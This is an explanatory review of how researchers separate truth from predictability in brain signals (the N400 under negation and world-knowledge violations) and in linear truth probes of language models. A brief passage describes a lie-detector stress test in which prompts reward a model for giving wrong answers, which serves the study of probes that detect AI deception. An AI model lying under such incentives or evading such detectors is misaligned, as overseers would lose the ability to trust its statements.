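# Separating factual truth from predictability in the internal signals of brains and language models

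## Truth, predictability and how each is measured

A sentence is true when the world is as the sentence describes it. A word is predictable when a reader or a computer program can guess it from the words before it. These properties are different, but they mostly occur together in ordinary text. For example, people who write "the capital of France is" usually write "Paris" next, so the true word is also the predictable one.

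That overlap makes it hard to identify a signal of truth inside a brain or a language model (a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word of a text). If the voltage on a reader's scalp, or some pattern of numbers inside the network, differs reliably between true and false sentences, the signal may track truth. But the false sentences probably also ended in less expected words, so a signal that tracks only expectation would show the same difference. Predictability is then a confound, a property that varies with truth in the test material and could explain the result by itself.

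Psychologists who record brain activity had trouble separating truth from predictability in the early 1980s, and researchers looking for a representation of truth in language models ran into the same problem in the 2020s. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists writing style, topic and the frequency of phrases in the training text as further confounds, so its experiments use an artificial world in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute.

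### Measuring expectation in readers

The oldest measure of predictability is the cloze task, in which people read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a boy who goes outside on a breezy day "to fly a...", and reports that 89% of the people who saw that fragment continued it with "kite".

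Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the summed electrical activity of large populations of neurons. The response to a single word is too small to see in the raw recording, so researchers cut out a short stretch around each word, line the stretches up at the moment the word appeared, and average them. As Beres (2017) explains in *Time is of the Essence*, fluctuations unrelated to the word cancel out over many trials, leaving only activity that recurs at the same delay. Researchers name the peaks of the averaged wave by their polarity and approximate timing.

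The N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word fits its context poorly. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, trace it to an experiment by Kutas and Hillyard, whose participants read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The N400 does not follow every kind of surprise. Beres notes that neither a final word in capital letters nor a singular noun where grammar requires a plural produces it.

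The N400 closely follows cloze probability. Nieuwland and colleagues recorded 334 readers in nine laboratories and found that a noun with 100% cloze produced an N400 that was 2.22 microvolts smaller than a noun with 0% cloze (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69). *Strong Prediction* (2024) cites earlier work in which the correlation between cloze probability and the N400 was as strong as −0.9. So when false sentences produce a larger N400 than true ones, researchers should rule out expectation before attributing the difference to truth.

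Cloze probability has two weaknesses. People complete the cloze task without time pressure, while the N400 arises within half a second, and Ettinger (2019) points out in *What BERT is not* that cloze probability and the N400 sometimes diverge. The task also often misses small probabilities. With 30 respondents, a word that one person in a hundred would supply goes unmentioned about three times out of four. Two words with a cloze probability of zero can therefore differ in how expected they are.

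### Measuring expectation in language models

For a language model no survey is necessary, because the model computes the probability of each word directly. This report uses "likelihood" for the probability that a model assigns to a word or to a whole text, usually as a logarithm. Researchers often turn it into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given its context:

surprisal(word) = −log p(word | context)

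With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one eighth has 3 bits. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. Long sentences and rare names lower that sum whether or not the sentence is true, so it is useful to compare versions of one sentence that differ in a single word.

The logarithm also changes the relative size of differences in probability. On this scale, a rise from 0.09 to 0.26 is as large as one from 0.26 to 0.74, as *Understanding the Effects of Constraint and Predictability in ERP* (2023) illustrates with log-transformed cloze values. Researchers have not settled whether processing effort follows the logarithm or the plain probability. Wong and colleagues find the evidence mixed, with more of it supporting the logarithm.

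Likelihood and cloze probability both measure predictability, but they do not always agree. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, reanalysed the nouns from the 334-reader experiment and found that surprisal from three language models, GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fitted the N400 better than cloze probability did. They had removed all words with zero cloze, which would have given the models an unfair advantage. Two words matched on cloze may therefore still differ in something else that the N400 responds to.

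### Reading truth from activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word position. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from such a list. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, uses probes to measure how well a straight boundary separates the classes at a given layer. The probes do not change the model or affect its training.

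A truth probe is trained to separate true from false statements. Most are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took activations from the punctuation mark that ends the statement, after finding that activations around that position affected whether the model then labeled the statement true or false.

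There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression adjusts them step by step until the predicted labels fit the training examples as well as possible. The difference-of-means method calculates them directly, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate methods and difference of means did reasonably well. Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate on larger models, but adding the difference-of-means directions to the activations usually had more effect on the model's answers.

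AUROC, the usual score for such a classifier, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. A high score shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from the activations. It does not show that the model uses that information, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses, or that truth is the property behind the label.

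### Four sentences about Paris

A small calculation shows where the ambiguity comes from. Take four sentences and code each for truth, *t*, and likelihood, *l*. True is +1 and false is −1; an expected ending is +1 and an unexpected one −1. Suppose that a probe's score is a mixture of the two,

s = a·t + b·l

where *a* is the weight on truth and *b* the weight on likelihood, neither of them negative.

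| Sentence | Truth *t* | Likelihood *l* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | a + b |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | −1 | −a − b |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | −a + b |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | a − b |

The coding assumes that "France" is still the expected word after "Paris is not in", and two findings make this plausible. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country after such a fragment. In the first experiment of this design, in 1983, the N400 was similarly unaffected by "not".

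In the affirmative sentences *l* equals *t*, so the score is (a + b)·t. A probe that depends only on truth (a = 1, b = 0) therefore gives the same scores as one that depends only on likelihood (a = 0, b = 1), and adding more sentences of the same kind does not distinguish them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". If the labels match on every training example, training a probe on either one is the same computation and produces the same probe.

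In the negated sentences, *l* equals −t, so the score becomes (a − b)·t. The probe classifies these sentences correctly only if *a* exceeds *b*. If *b* is larger, the probe scores false sentences above true ones, and its AUROC on negated sentences is 0.

Pooling affirmative and negated sentences can hide this failure. If a = 1 and b = 3, the true sentences score 4 (affirmative) and −2 (negated), and the false ones score −4 and 2. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the probe gets an AUROC of 0.75 even though it gets every negated sentence backwards. Computing AUROC separately for each group would show the failure.

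Such reversals happen, and the rival feature can be something other than likelihood. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a classifier that used only word patterns, not activations. After training on statements of the form "x is larger than y", it got every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe on a 13-billion-parameter model, trained and tested on the same two sets of statements, was right 7% of the time.

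The next comparison holds likelihood constant. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have l = +1, so the likelihood term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other: (a + b) − (−a + b) = 2a. However, the false sentence contains the word "not", and a probe might respond to that as well. In the pair with l = −1, the true sentence contains the "not", and "Paris is not in Japan" minus "Paris is in Japan" is again 2a. Averaging the two differences removes the effect of "not" as well as that of likelihood.

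### What a balanced training set removes

The same arithmetic explains why many researchers train probes on affirmative and negated statements together. Let *x* be the vector of activations, and suppose that it carries truth along one direction, *u*, and likelihood along another, *v*:

x = t·u + l·v + everything else

If a dataset has only affirmative statements, the true ones average u + v and the false ones average −u − v. The difference of means is 2u + 2v, which includes likelihood (v) as strongly as truth (u). If the dataset also has an equal number of negated statements, the true statements average u, because the +v from "Paris is in France" cancels the −v from "Paris is not in Japan". The false statements average −u, so the difference is 2u.

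Real statements are less tidy, since truth and likelihood correlate imperfectly and by different amounts in the two sets. Write r(aff) and r(neg) for the two correlations. If the sets are equally large, half true and half false, and likelihood has the same spread in both, the difference of means is

2u + [r(aff) + r(neg)]·v

The likelihood part vanishes only if the correlations for affirmative and negated statements are equal and opposite. On their statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark measured 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Balancing the two kinds would leave 0.22·v, compared with 1.70·v for affirmative statements alone. This would remove roughly seven eighths of the confound in that dataset. If negated sentences are generally less likely, that doesn't add to the confound, because the same proportion of true and false statements are negated.

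A direction with no *v* term can still give a score that depends on likelihood. The score is the dot product of the direction and *x*, so if the direction is 2u, a statement's likelihood enters with weight b = 2u·v, which is zero only when *u* and *v* are perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark correct for this kind of interference by accounting for how activations vary within the true and false classes, which turns the boundary away from the interfering feature. They apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements. Logistic regression makes much the same adjustment automatically. Neither method helps when truth and likelihood always agree in the training set.

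### Four kinds of control

The calculation suggests four ways to keep predictability from passing for truth.

*Crossing* means testing every combination of true and false with expected and unexpected, as the four Paris sentences do. Negation is the easiest way to do this, but it works only if "not" leaves expectations unchanged, as the table assumes. If readers or models do adjust to the negation in a given context, the true word becomes the expected one again, and a correct response to negated sentences is no longer evidence for truth over likelihood.

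*Matching* means choosing true and false endings that are equally expected, so that any remaining difference is 2a. Suitable endings are hard to find because being false makes a word unlikely. In *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014) wrote sentences with no obvious continuation, but the true words still had an average cloze probability of 8.9%, compared with 0% for the false ones.

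*Reversing* means arranging the context so that the false answer is the likely one throughout. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts full of wrong answers that a stated scoring rule rewards. A probe that fails badly on such material gives likelihood more weight than truth (b > a). A probe that passes can still draw a large part of its score from likelihood, as one with a = 3 and b = 2 does.

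*Removing* predictability statistically means measuring it for every item and estimating the effect of truth after allowing for it, typically by regressing the signal on both. The estimate depends on the items in which truth and predictability diverge. If the two correlate at r, the variance of the estimated truth effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about ten at r = 0.95. At r = 1, as in the affirmative Paris sentences, the effect cannot be estimated. Regression also removes only the predictability that the measure captures, in the form the analyst assumes. Differences in predictability among zero-cloze words therefore stay in the data, as does any curvature that a straight line misses.

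A related technique deletes the likelihood direction from the activations before passing them to the probe. It also fails on the affirmative sentences, because the same direction, u + v, separates both likely from unlikely and true from false.

### What else "true" might mean

Plausibility is the concept closest to both truth and predictability. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, give the example of someone who, before entering, knocks on the door, the window or the straw. Few people would guess "window", but it makes a plausible sentence, whereas "straw" is both unpredictable and implausible. Researchers measure plausibility by asking people how likely the described event is. To separate it from predictability, they usually keep cloze probability very low and vary only plausibility. A plausible statement can also be false, such as "Sydney is the capital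 of Australia".

Brain researchers also distinguish world-knowledge violations from semantic anomalies. A world-knowledge violation makes sense but is false given what people know, such as Martin and colleagues' sentence that the Beatles were lawyers in the 60s. A semantic anomaly combines words that do not go together sensibly, as when "horses" replaces "lawyers" in that sentence. A signal that separates true sentences from anomalous ones may therefore reflect whether a sentence makes sense rather than whether it is true.

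A reader's brain can respond only to what that reader believes is true, and readers differ. Martin and colleagues had their readers rate the sentences afterwards and based their analysis on each person's own ratings. The readers rated 80% of the true sentences as true and 73% of the world-knowledge violations as false. For language models, the corresponding worry is that a signal may track common belief instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate what is true from what most people think. Negation does not solve this problem, because belief and truth stay aligned in all four sentences of the table. "Paris is not in Japan", for example, is an unlikely string of words, but it is true and nearly everyone believes it.

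Finally, a context can make a false answer the expected one. A model told to name the wrong country follows its instructions if it puts Paris in Egypt, and one told to play a flat-earther should deny that the Earth is round. In such cases, researchers have to decide what a truth probe should report. von Klinski and colleagues use the model's "default belief", which they define as the stance its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. They check this belief by sampling five answers to each question and drop questions where those answers disagree with the facts.

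## Negation in brain studies

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used negation in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* to find out what the N400 responds to, three years after Kutas and Hillyard reported it. They thought it might reflect a process that checks whether statements are true as people read them. But a false statement such as "A robin is a vehicle" also pairs two mismatched words, which alone could produce the N400. Adding "not" separates the two explanations, as in the sentences about Paris, because it makes the statement true but keeps the mismatched words.

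### Robins, birds and vehicles

Participants saw category statements one term at a time, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and indicated by hand whether each was true or false. True and false statements were equally common. Between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last term, false affirmative sentences produced a more negative voltage than true ones, whereas true negated sentences produced a more negative voltage than false ones.

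Response times followed the same pattern. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) reports that Fischler's participants verified true affirmative sentences faster than false ones, but false negated sentences faster than true ones.

| Sentence | Truth | N400 to the last word | Response, compared with the other sentence of the same polarity |
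|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird. | true | smaller | faster |
| A robin is a vehicle. | false | larger | slower |
| A robin is not a bird. | false | smaller | faster |
| A robin is not a vehicle. | true | larger | slower |

The mismatching word produced the larger N400 both with and without negation. If the N400 tracked falsehood, "bird" would have produced the larger response in "A robin is not a bird". Wiswede and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, describe the N400 as equally strong for "A robin is a truck" and "A robin is not a truck". If so, true and false sentences produce the same N400 when averaged over the two polarities. Yet the participants had worked out which sentences were true, since they were able to verify the negated ones.

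The experiment therefore counts against truth as the source of the N400 difference, but predictability or word association could still explain it. "Bird" is the expected word after "A robin is", and it is also strongly associated with "robin", meaning that the two words are linked in memory whatever the sentence asserts. Association and predictability usually occur together, and in Fischler's sentences they always do.

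### The two-step account

Fischler and colleagues explained their result with an existing model of how people verify sentences. In this model, a reader represents "A sparrow is not a vehicle" as a supposition (a sparrow is a vehicle) and a denial of it. The reader compares the supposition with memory before applying the denial. The N400 would then reflect only the comparison, in which "sparrow" and "vehicle" mismatch whether or not the sentence contains "not".

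Clark and Chase had worked out what such a process implies for response times in 1972, using pictures of a star and a plus sign. Staab, Urbach and Kutas (2008), in *Negation Processing in Context Is Not (Always) Delayed*, describe the steps. The reader starts with the provisional answer "true" and switches it at every mismatch. For Fischler's sentences this works out as follows:

- "A robin is a bird" needs no switch.
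- "A robin is a vehicle" needs one.
- "A robin is not a bird" needs one, because the supposition matches memory but the denial does not.
- "A robin is not a vehicle" needs two, from true to false and back to true.

Each switch takes time, and so does representing the "not". The true negated sentence should therefore take longest, followed by the false negated one, and Clark and Chase found this order.

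Readers use most other linguistic information as soon as it arrives, so it is not obvious why they would be slower to use "not". Staab and colleagues offer an explanation of Fischler's result that doesn't require a delay. People normally use negation to deny something a listener might otherwise suppose. When "A robin is not a..." appears without context, readers can base their suppositions only on general knowledge about robins, so they still expect "bird". Negation can also make the ending harder to guess. Staab and colleagues point out that "The capital of France is" has one reasonable completion, while "The capital of France is not" has hundreds.

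Bare category statements can't be used to tell the explanations apart, because both predict a larger N400 for "vehicle". That requires a context in which "not" changes which word readers expect. If readers apply the negation only after completing the proposition, the N400 should be the same as in the affirmative version. If they apply it immediately, the N400 should be smaller for the word that the negated context makes likely.

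### Making negation natural

*When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) compared natural with unnatural negations. A negation is "pragmatically licensed" if it is informative, usually because someone could plausibly have thought otherwise. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" is licensed. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is equally true but unlicensed, because hardly anyone would think they were dangerous.

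Nieuwland and Kuperberg wrote 320 sets of four sentences, combining "is" and "isn't" with opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous". Thirty students rated sentences from 1 to 5 for truth and for how natural they would be in a real conversation. The researchers then kept the 120 sets whose true negated sentences were rated most natural and the 120 whose true negated sentences were rated least natural. These sentences averaged 3.90 for naturalness in the first group and 1.93 in the second, but 4.52 and 4.77 for truth. Changing "is" to "isn't" reverses which of the two opposites makes the sentence true, so differences between the words themselves cancel out over each set of four.

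The analysis covered 24 readers, who read for comprehension and did not have to judge truth. In the licensed sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, and this difference was about the same with and without negation. The F statistic, which is around 1 when conditions do not differ, was 16.46 for the effect of truth and 0.012 for the change in that effect between affirmative and negated sentences. In the unlicensed sentences, the truth effect appeared only in the affirmative versions (F = 15.32). Under negation, true and false words both produced a large N400 and did not differ reliably (F = 0.78).

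The results for the licensed sentences are hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence in which readers always process negation later, since readers had evidently taken "isn't" into account within half a second of the critical word. But they don't show that the N400 tracks truth. Nieuwland and Kuperberg chose the sentences by naturalness, not by cloze probability, and they suggest that pragmatic knowledge may work by building expectations about upcoming words. Someone who has read "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very" probably expects "dangerous", which is also the true word. Truth and predictability then agree in negated sentences as well as affirmative ones.

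The unlicensed sentences are more informative about truth because their true and false endings were both unexpected. Nieuwland and Kuperberg argue that "Bulletproof vests aren't very" is more usually followed by a word like "comfortable" or "cheap" than by "dangerous", which is trivially true. "Safe" is also unlikely because it would be false. In these sentences, truth made no reliable difference to the N400. Two opposing effects could still explain this null result, since the association between vests and safety may have reduced the response to "safe" while its falsity increased it.

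Even these unnatural negations did not reproduce Fischler's reversal, in which the false negated sentence produced a smaller N400 than the true one. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suspect that the association between "robin" and "bird" was stronger than the one between bulletproof vests and safety. Fischler's participants also saw sentences repeatedly and had to judge whether they were true. Given these differences, Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that readers may sometimes process negation in two stages.

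Staab and colleagues used short stories with two options. In one, a flight attendant can offer Joe only pretzels or cookies. If Joe wants something salty, he buys the pretzels and does not buy the cookies, so a reader can work out the last word whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. The N400 to that word showed that negation had changed what readers expected. Two further experiments measured verification times and indicated that readers need enough time and processing capacity for negation to change their expectations.

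### World knowledge without a context

Fischler's false sentences were also absurd, since robins and vehicles have little in common. Dudschig, Mackenzie and colleagues (2018), in *Negation and the N400*, added world-knowledge violations. They used German sentences of the form "Zebras/Ladybirds/Thoughts are (not) stripy." Negation makes the ladybird sentence true and the zebra sentence false, while the sentence about thoughts remains nonsensical.

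In the first experiment, with 28 readers, "not" came just before the adjective. In the second, with 31, it came at the start of the sentence ("It is not true that zebras are stripy"), which gave readers more time to prepare for a negated ending. The table shows voltages averaged over affirmative and negated sentences. A more negative value means a larger N400.

| Subject of the sentence | "not" before the adjective | "not" at the start |
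|---|---|---|
| Zebras | −1.21 microvolts | −0.86 microvolts |
| Ladybirds | −2.54 microvolts | −2.41 microvolts |
| Thoughts | −2.98 microvolts | −3.32 microvolts |

Negation did not reliably change this pattern in either experiment. "Ladybirds are not stripy" still produced a larger N400 than "Zebras are not stripy", although only the ladybird sentence is true. A null result can reflect a small sample, so Dudschig and colleagues also compared two statistical models of the combined data. The data were about 143 times more probable under the model that ignored whether a sentence was negated.

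The second experiment weakens the idea that readers just need more time to register the word "not". The result is still consistent with the two-step account, in which readers apply the negation only after processing the complete proposition, however early "not" appears. But expectation explains the result equally well, because "stripy" is still the most natural continuation of "It is not true that zebras are". Dudschig and colleagues add that their readers may have processed the negation without this showing in the N400.

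Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, used more similar words to make their sentences true or false. For example, they described George Clooney as an actor or a singer, with and without "not". Among 31 readers, false affirmative sentences produced a voltage 0.69 microvolts more negative than true ones over the right rear of the head. True negated sentences produced a voltage 0.39 microvolts more negative than false ones, but this difference was not reliable.

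Haase and colleagues suggest that the smaller reversal may reflect a "partially incremental" use of negation, in which readers apply some of it immediately. Their data support this only weakly. If negation had no influence, the two false-minus-true differences would be equal and opposite, and their average would be zero. The average was −0.15 microvolts, and the overall effect of truth was not reliable. Other raters also found the negated sentences unnatural, scoring them 2.3 to 2.4 on a four-point scale, compared with more than 3.1 for the affirmative ones. This experiment therefore does not test licensed negation.

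### Signals that appear later

Even if the N400 doesn't depend on the truth of a bare negated sentence, truth might affect the voltage at another moment. One way to check is to measure the response after the reader has finished the sentence. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, Lüdtke and colleagues (2008) showed a picture after a sentence such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost". When the picture came 250 milliseconds later, the response to it depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured thing, regardless of "no". Dudschig and colleagues report that after 1,500 milliseconds, the N400 to the picture also depended on whether it matched the meaning of the whole sentence.

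In *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011), 18 people listened to statements such as "Dogs cannot bark" and "Dogs cannot speak", with a similar pause, here 1.5 seconds long, before the last word. They silently judged whether each statement was true. False endings produced a more negative voltage than true ones at the back of the head from 300 to 600 milliseconds. From 600 to 1,000 milliseconds, they produced a more negative voltage at the front and a more positive one over the parietal region, towards the back. Each of these later effects appeared in 16 of the 18 listeners.

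Word association cannot explain these differences, because "bark" is associated with "dogs" and should have been easier to process. Predictability could explain them, since the pause gave listeners time to think of something that dogs cannot do, and Herbert and Kübler did not measure which endings people expected. They also used no affirmative sentences, so the study doesn't show whether the same signals distinguish true from false in sentences without "not".

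Wiswede and colleagues tested both affirmative and negated sentences. According to Haase and colleagues' summary, one group judged whether sentences were true, while another only compared sentences for identity. Both groups had a larger N400 when the subject and the last word did not match, as in Fischler's experiment. The group that judged truth also had a later negativity for false sentences, between 500 and 800 milliseconds in affirmative sentences and between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds in negated ones.

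This later signal tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, and its delay after negation roughly fits the two-step account. However, it was absent in the group that did not have to judge truth, so it may reflect deliberate evaluation, or preparation to answer "false", rather than something that happens whenever people read a false sentence.

Farshchi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, used speech without artificial pauses. Thirty-two people heard, for instance, that a new biography was "authorized", "not authorized" or "unauthorized" and that its details were therefore "correct" or "wrong". They reported whether each sentence made logical sense. After "authorized", the ill-fitting word produced an N400 about 0.77 microvolts larger than the fitting one, followed by a positive deflection. After "not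 authorized", the N400 did not differ reliably, but the ill-fitting word produced a voltage 0.90 microvolts more positive between 650 and 800 milliseconds. With "unauthorized", a positive difference of 0.73 microvolts appeared only after 800 milliseconds and was not quite reliable.

The delay fits a late effect of negation. But if listeners had initially ignored "not", "wrong" should have produced the larger N400 after "not authorized", and it did not. In the team's earlier experiment with written versions of the sentences, both endings produced equally large N400s after "not". These null results are fairly weak evidence, since each listener in the 2023 experiment heard only about 17 sentences per condition. The sentences also test whether one clause follows sensibly from another more than whether a statement is true, since an unauthorized biography can have all its facts right.

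### Delay or expectation

The clearest test varies predictability separately from polarity. *To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025) reports five experiments that did this with sentences about pictures. The experiments varied how many continuations the context allowed, in the same way for affirmative and negated sentences. In strongly constraining contexts, where readers could predict a specific ending, false sentences produced larger N400s than true ones. In weakly constraining contexts, true sentences produced the larger N400s. Both results held for affirmative and negated sentences.

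If a delay in applying "not" caused Fischler's reversal, the truth effect should change direction when sentences change from affirmative to negative. In these experiments, it changed direction with the context instead. When the context was weak, the N400 was larger for true affirmative sentences than for false ones, so the N400 can fail to match truth even without negation. Nieuwland had earlier found a related dependence on cloze probability with quantifiers such as "few".

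In Spychalska's experiments, the size of the truth effects differed between affirmative and negated sentences. Negation also produced a long-lasting positive voltage in all five experiments, which Spychalska and colleagues attribute to inhibition, the suppression of the negated idea. Readers were therefore responding to the negation itself, even in contexts where the N400 did not differ between true and false sentences in the usual direction.

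*Informative Use of Negation* helps separate predictability from naturalness. Participants guessed the meanings of invented words, and a sentence such as "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess. The negation was highly informative but left the N400 unchanged, which is a problem for the view that licensing alone is enough for negation to change it. Expectation may explain the result, because "A crilge is not a" does little to predict the next word, and a learner who has guessed "fish" may still find "fish" the easiest word to process.

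Low predictability cannot be the whole reason why people find true negated sentences difficult to judge. Rück and colleagues showed 40 participants pairs of shapes with sentences such as "The circle is not white", which avoided word associations like the one between "robin" and "bird". When the shapes differed in only one respect besides form, the last word of a true negated sentence had a cloze probability of 83.5%, compared with 3% for a false one. Participants still verified the true sentences no faster than the false ones, and made more mistakes on them.

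Rück and colleagues suggest that the similar patterns in response times and N400s may have different causes. Clark and Chase's sequence of switches could describe how people decide whether to answer "true" or "false", while the N400 reflects association and predictability during reading. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, propose another way to reconcile the two approaches. They argue that a negated sentence is a strong cue that the corresponding positive idea is under discussion. Readers might then consider the positive idea because the context suggests it, even if the brain doesn't have to process it first.

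On the present evidence, expectation better explains the N400 results. It accounts for the licensed sentences and the reversals in Spychalska's experiments, whereas a fixed delay fits neither. Truth judgments may still take longer under negation, as the response times and later signals suggest, but one cannot infer this from an unchanged N400. Rück and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, since some researchers assume that readers apply negation immediately and test whether the N400 registers it, while others assume that the N400 would register it and test whether readers apply it. A separate cloze test of the negated fragments would at least show whether "not" changes the word readers expect.

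## World-knowledge violations in brain studies

Replacing one word with another that fits the topic but not the facts can make a sentence false without adding "not". The reader has no negation to process, and the false sentence makes as much sense as the true one. If the false word produces a larger N400, the reader's knowledge of the world has affected the signal within half a second. But the reader may have reacted only because the word was unexpected, rather than because it made the sentence false.

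### Yellow, white and sour trains

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Hagoort, Hald, Bastiaansen and Petersson published in 2004, and that Metzner, von der Malsburg and colleagues, in *Brain responses to world-knowledge violations*, later tried to replicate. Dutch participants read sentences in three versions:

- "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded" is true, as most Dutch people know.
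- With "white" instead of "yellow", the sentence is a world-knowledge violation. Trains can be white, but Dutch ones are not.
- With "sour", it is a semantic anomaly, because "sour" applies to tastes and foods.

According to some theories of language, readers first work out what a sentence means and only then compare it with what they know. If so, "sour" should affect the signal earlier than "white" does, and perhaps in different parts of the brain.

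Thirty people read the sentences, 40 per condition, with a new word every 600 milliseconds. Between 300 and 550 milliseconds after the critical word, false and anomalous words both produced a larger N400 than true ones (F = 27.4 for false, 73.0 for anomalous). The effect was slightly larger for anomalous words. It began at about 300 milliseconds for both, with no reliable difference in onset or scalp distribution.

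Hagoort and colleagues also presented the sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. False and anomalous words both raised activity in the left inferior frontal cortex, compared with true words. Earlier recordings from electrodes inside the skull had identified this region as one source of the N400. fMRI is too slow to show which of two events came first within half a second, so the evidence for simultaneity comes from the EEG.

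Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers integrate word meaning and world knowledge in the same time window, and that they notice untrue sentences as quickly as nonsensical ones.

The two kinds of violation did differ in the rhythms of the EEG. Hald, Bastiaansen and Hagoort (2006) explain in *EEG theta and gamma responses to semantic violations in online sentence processing* that averaging largely removes these rhythms because their phase varies from trial to trial. Researchers therefore measure the strength of each frequency in single trials. In the 2004 data, gamma activity (35 to 45 cycles per second) increased after false words but not after true or anomalous ones. Theta activity (4 to 7 cycles per second) increased in all three conditions, most strongly after anomalous words. Hagoort and colleagues inferred that the brain keeps a record of what made a sentence hard to interpret.

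### What the replications found

The larger N400 for words that make a sentence false is well established. However, "white" and "yellow" are different words and might produce different responses regardless of truth. Metzner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the response to the same word, "France", in German versions of "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France". In 32 people who read word by word, the false sentences produced a larger N400, with the difference peaking at 420 milliseconds. Another 49 people read whole sentences at their own pace while a camera tracked their eyes, and the difference peaked 378 milliseconds after they first looked at the critical word. These readers also spent longer on that word before moving on when the sentence was false, 379 milliseconds compared with 351.

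Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) also kept the critical word identical, for both world-knowledge violations and anomalies, and their results agreed with those of the original study. The effect occurs in listening as well as reading. Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort (2007), in *The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension*, describe two earlier experiments in which people read or heard that Amsterdam is a very "old", "new" or "thin" city. The N400 effects for "new" and "thin" had the same onset and peak.

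Using the same critical word rules out differences in length or general frequency, but not in predictability, because a reader who sees "Rome is the capital of" expects "Italy".

Two later studies did not replicate the 2004 gamma result. Metzner and colleagues found no gamma difference in either of their experiments, and the theta difference was only marginal in the first (p < 0.06) and absent in the second. Their critical word usually came at the end of the sentence, unlike in 2004, but they saw no reason why this would remove the gamma effect and leave the N400 intact. In the 2006 study by Hald and colleagues, which compared only true and anomalous sentences, gamma activity increased after true words, whereas in 2004 it had increased only after false ones. Because these results are so inconsistent, gamma activity can't serve as a marker of falsehood.

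### Sense before truth

Martin and colleagues questioned whether readers detect nonsense and falsehood at the same time. They argued that strong expectations could have hidden a difference in the 2004 experiment. One of its sentences was "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited Germany". Hardly any word except "Germany" fits there, so the false "Vietnam" and the nonsensical "gravity" both violate the same strong expectation.

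Their own sentences left more options open. One said that a jewellery store sells "bracelets", "croissants" or "brains". The true word was on average only the third most common completion in the cloze task. Eighteen people read the sentences, and the researchers compared the conditions at every millisecond:

| Comparison | First lasting difference |
|---|---|
| Anomalous and true words | 150 milliseconds |
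| Anomalous and false words | 150 milliseconds |
| False and true words | about 350 milliseconds |

The early difference was that anomalous words produced a smaller P2, a positive peak around 200 milliseconds after a word. From 350 to 550 milliseconds, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, and anomalous words produced the largest. Martin and colleagues conclude that readers access literal meaning about 200 milliseconds before factual knowledge. They see this as compatible with the 2004 result, which concerned the N400 and not earlier responses.

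The 200-millisecond gap is probably less exact than it looks, because anomalous words had a larger effect, and a large effect reaches statistical significance sooner than a small one that starts at the same moment. The sentences whose truth readers did not know also make sense, so if the early response reflected only literal meaning, it should have been the same for them as for true sentences. But like anomalous sentences, they produced a smaller P2 at the front of the head than true sentences did. Martin and colleagues suggest that the P2 also reflects an inability to check whether a sentence is plausible. World knowledge would then affect the early response too, although the evidence comes from only about 11 sentences per reader.

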